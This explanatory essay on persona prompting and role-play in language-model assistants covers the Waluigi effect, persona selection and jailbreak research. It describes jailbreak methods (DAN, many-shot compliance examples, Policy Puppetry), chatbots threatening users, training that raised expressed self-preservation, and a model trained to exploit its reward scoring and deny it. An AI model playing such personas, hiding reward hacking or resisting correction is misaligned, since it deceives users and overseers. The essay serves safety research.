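Shanahan and colleagues, who see no true self behind any of a model's roles, would accept most of the sceptic's objection. In their view, a chatbot that threatens its user is drawing on training text that contains bad human behaviour as well as good.

The view that a model is role-playing when it answers as a villain also applies to the polite Assistant. On this view, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" because a knowledgeable, helpful character would. A developer who accepts this can't dismiss a villain's answers as mere role-play and then cite the Assistant's refusals as proof of sincere values.

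The view is less certain to hold for the products people use. Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models, and they say it is unclear how well their account applies after further training, which may blur the distinction between the model and its characters. They also cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, in which some training on human feedback made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. If training can make a model consistently give one kind of answer, the model has something like a disposition, even if nobody is "behind" it.

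### A real character, loosely held

Marks, Lindsey and Olah think a trained model does have such a disposition. On their account, each training example is evidence about which of the base model's many characters the Assistant is. Examples of honest answers make honest versions of the Assistant more probable and devious versions less probable. Training narrows the range of likely characters without reducing it to a single fixed one, and the conversation narrows it further.

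Lu and colleagues measured what this default character resembles in three models. In all three, the Assistant's activations were close to those for a generalist, but the closest traits varied. Gemma's Assistant was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to educational and meticulous, and Llama's to diplomatic and supportive. Lu and colleagues distinguish building a good character from keeping the model in it. A persona attack mainly tests whether the model stays in character, so a model can fail even if its developer built the character well.

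An attack might also change the model's estimate of what the Assistant is like without replacing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues explain one jailbreak that uses no persona this way. It fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which gives the model overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything. The insider-trading broker, with his own job and past, is clearly a different character from the Assistant, but a nameless "unrestricted mode" could be a new character or a worse version of the Assistant.

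The best evidence that the Assistant is more than one role among many comes from text in which it isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model preferred, and tails meant a very harmful task. The model had to continue the user's message, so it was predicting the flip rather than choosing a task. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, which also swapped the sides of the coin, it gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

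The Assistant's preferences evidently influence at least some text outside its own replies, which is hard to explain if the model only plays whatever part the text suggests. But the influence is uneven. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a cat poem without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing the poem, much as a base model would. They also ran the coin test without an installed persona, so it doesn't show how far the Assistant's preferences persist while the model plays a villain.

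### What the system does, whoever is speaking

For safety, it may not matter which account of the Assistant is correct. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model prompted to sell cars for more than they are worth. To play the dishonest dealer well, the model should mislead a buyer who knows only a car's mileage about its age, and a buyer who knows only its age about its mileage. Both buyers could overpay, even though on their view the model has no literal intention to deceive. They conclude that once a model can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real consequences.

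Marks and colleagues give an example in which someone looking for a dishonest character would miss the problem. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for that subject. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know and Alice isn't asked, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system knows.

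This is the right standard for deciding whether an attack did harm. It is less useful for prediction, because a developer can't tell from a list of harmful answers which new prompts will produce more of them. To predict that, the developer needs some account of how characters work, even an imperfect one.

### Does training a character also train its opposite?

On one such account, the effort to make the Assistant good also makes a bad version easier to call up. Cleo Nardo popularised this idea in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) and named it after Waluigi, Luigi's rival in Nintendo's video games. In Nardo's example, a prompt introduces a chatbot called Bob who insists he hates croissants. A reader who met Bob in a novel might suspect that he secretly loves them, and a model trained on novels would give that possibility some weight. Rules also tend to appear near people who break them.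 For example, a forum that bans a topic probably has users who want to discuss it.

Nardo's other main argument is that most of the information needed to specify a character goes into defining traits such as politeness and deceit, and very little into saying whether the character has them. Once a developer has specified a polite, honest Assistant, specifying a rude, deceitful one requires only reversing a few traits. Nardo considered DAN the perfect opposite of the character that OpenAI had trained.

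Nardo defines the Waluigi effect as training a model to have a property and thereby making the opposite property easier to elicit. If that means easier than before training, it is false for the conduct that matters most here. Understanding AI reports that base models will readily explain how to make methamphetamine when prompted, while a trained Assistant normally refuses unless someone attacks it. Nardo's arguments better support the weaker claim that the Assistant's opposite is easier to elicit than an unrelated character that differs from the Assistant just as much.

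Some evidence supports the weaker claim. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which a model learned to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. But both versions appear in the films, so the model may have recalled the evil character rather than inverted the good one. Wolf and colleagues' conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour more distinct is also consistent with the weaker claim.

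Other work is theoretical or points in no clear direction:

- *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a model as a combination of several personas and works out a mechanism for the effect, which is an argument that it could happen and not a measurement.
- *thoughts on the waluigi effect* (2023) argues that training won't make the opposite easier to elicit when the desired trait is simple and both it and its opposite are already in the training data.
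- *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute, so there was no uniform shift for or against the effect.

Nardo also conjectured that a conversation will eventually switch to the bad character and stay there. One openly rebellious reply permanently rules out the loyal character, but polite replies never rule out a rebel, because he can pretend to be loyal. A commenter answered with an example. Suppose the loyal character always writes A, the rebel writes A or B with equal probability, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds that the character is loyal, and the chance of ever seeing a B is at most 50%, however long the conversation lasts.

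Another commenter defended the conjecture by pointing out that models have limited memory. If the model can read only the last ten replies, the rebel still has a probability of 1 in 1,025 after ten As. A B should then appear about once in 2,050 replies, and if the rebel writes only B after its first B, the model never recovers. But with a memory of twenty replies, the same calculation gives about one B in 2.1 million replies, so the danger shrinks very quickly as memory grows. Nardo accepted the point about memory but conceded that the collapse isn't inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

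Nardo's observational evidence was a set of conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. People collected these conversations because they went badly, so they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot recovers. After playing the broker, Qwen moved back towards the Assistant in response to a few ordinary questions, so the collapse is not always permanent.

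Nardo also argued that training on human feedback can't remove a rebellious character that behaves well while people are watching. That is plausible, since its answers would earn the same scores as a loyal character's. But equal scores wouldn't lead training to favour the rebel either. As one commenter objected, training would make the problem worse only if the rebel somehow gained more from it than the loyal character did.

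### Harm that the prompt did not ask for

One way to test these accounts is to check whether harm spreads beyond what the persona prompt described. Some spread is expected from role-play, because an improviser fills in missing details. Copilot's threats as SupremacyAGI went well beyond the message that produced them, but they suited a tyrannical machine. Harm that doesn't follow from the character is more revealing. In Collu and colleagues' tests, Gemini-1.5-flash became much more compliant even as "James Smith", a name with no criminal associations. This suggests that its refusals depended partly on speaking as the Assistant, as we would expect if the model holds the Assistant character only loosely.

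Training can spread harm much further. Marks and colleagues discuss work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks began to express a desire to harm humans. When other researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying, but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

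A persona prompt involves no training, so the comparison is only an analogy. Still, it suggests that harm a user requests is weaker evidence about the model than harm the model adds unasked. For example, if a prompt describes a liar, a lie in the reply is weak evidence about the Assistant's own character.

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) trained models to show one trait and measured the effect on other traits. It calls the account of Marks and colleagues "directionally correct" but found the effects hard to predict. Even training that targeted no particular trait made the small model Qwen3.5-9B more like its base model. For one training method, the changes from this general drift correlated at 0.58 with the changes from training on a specific trait. Some apparent spread of a bad character may therefore come from a weakening of the Assistant character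 rather than from the bad character itself.

### When the prompt is gone

It would also be informative if the harm continued after the persona prompt was removed. The test should remove the character's description but leave his earlier replies in the context. Removing the whole conversation would tell us nothing, because the weights haven't changed and the Assistant's usual behaviour must return whichever account is right. If the harm continued with only the description removed, that would show that the Assistant's usual behaviour doesn't easily return. It wouldn't show that the villain had been there all along, since his replies would still be part of the model's input.

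If the Assistant behaved harmfully in new conversations that contain no trace of the persona, that would be much stronger evidence about its own character. Researchers would have to find such behavior more often than ordinary variation between replies could explain, and they would probably look for its cause in training.

### Can the model still judge what it did?

A model playing a villain might still be able to classify the villain's answer as breaking the Assistant's rules. ChatGPT's double answers, one cautious and one as DAN, show that this is possible. But a correct classification wouldn't prove that the Assistant's standards were guiding the answer, because a model can have information about an identity without speaking or acting from it, as Paul's case showed.

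*Split Personality Training* comes closest to testing such judgement under attack. The researchers trained an honest reviewing persona into a small set of extra weights, which stay off while the main model replies. Software then switches them on and inserts a request for a review, and the reviewer explains what it finds and ends with a pass or a fail. The software removes the review from the conversation so it can't affect later replies.

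In the jailbreak test, the researchers used DAN, the newer Policy Puppetry technique and an automated attacker against Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B. An attack succeeded only if the main model wrote something harmful and the reviewer passed it. None of the 30 attempts aimed only at the main model succeeded, while direct attacks on the reviewer succeeded after about four attempts on average. With the added instruction, Qwen's reviewer withstood 50 attempts.

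The 30 failed attempts show that deceiving the main character doesn't automatically deceive the reviewer. But the sample is small, and such attempts could still succeed up to about 10% of the time. Any attempt that the main model refused would not have tested the reviewer.

They are even weaker evidence about an ordinary Assistant, which has no such extra weights. The researchers trained reviewers on examples covering 11 topics, including jailbreak attempts, and gave them a new instruction after the attack had taken effect. An Assistant that has just spoken as a villain has had neither that training nor a new instruction.

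For the paper's main experiment, researchers had trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and never to admit it. With the extra weights, the reviewer detected 96.6% of the affected replies. Without them, the same model admitted none, even when given the same review text. This model had learned to deny what it did, so its failure doesn't show that an ordinary Assistant would also fail. The result does show that extra training can recover a judgement that the model would otherwise withhold.

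A more relevant experiment would use an unmodified model. After the model answered as the villain, researchers would ask it to judge the answer by the Assistant's rules, once with the persona text still in the context and once in a new conversation containing only the request and the answer. If the model labelled the answer a violation only in the new conversation, the persona had impaired its judgement. If it did so both times, it could still apply the rules, and the persona had changed only whether it followed them.

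### How to describe a result obtained in character

*LLM Persona Unlearning* has a notation that helps to state such results exactly. It writes the expected strength of a trait p as

E_p(θ; c, x)

where θ stands for the model's weights, c for the prompt that sets the persona and x for the situation. A trait can score low under the Assistant's usual prompt and high when c asks for it. A persona experiment keeps θ and x the same and changes c, so what it measures is how much the prompt changes the behaviour of one fixed model. It doesn't show that one value of c reveals the real model and the others hide it.

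A researcher should therefore name the model and its version, describe the persona and where its text was placed, and say which reply was scored and who or what judged it. The researcher should also test the same requests without the persona for comparison. For example, Shah and colleagues' data support the claim that GPT-4 judged 61% of Claude 2's first replies harmful when given persona prompts written by GPT-4, compared with 1.4% without them. This claim is about how the model behaved under these conditions, which is worrying enough because anyone could have supplied such prompts.

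The prompts supplied the hateful characters that Claude 2 played, and the experiment did not measure what the model wants, so the results do not show that Claude 2 secretly wants to spread hatred. If playing a hateful character showed that a model was hateful, playing an angel would show that it was good, and Qwen's angel was about as far from the Assistant as its demon. To support a claim about the Assistant's own character, a researcher would have to find hatred in conversations where nobody had asked for it.
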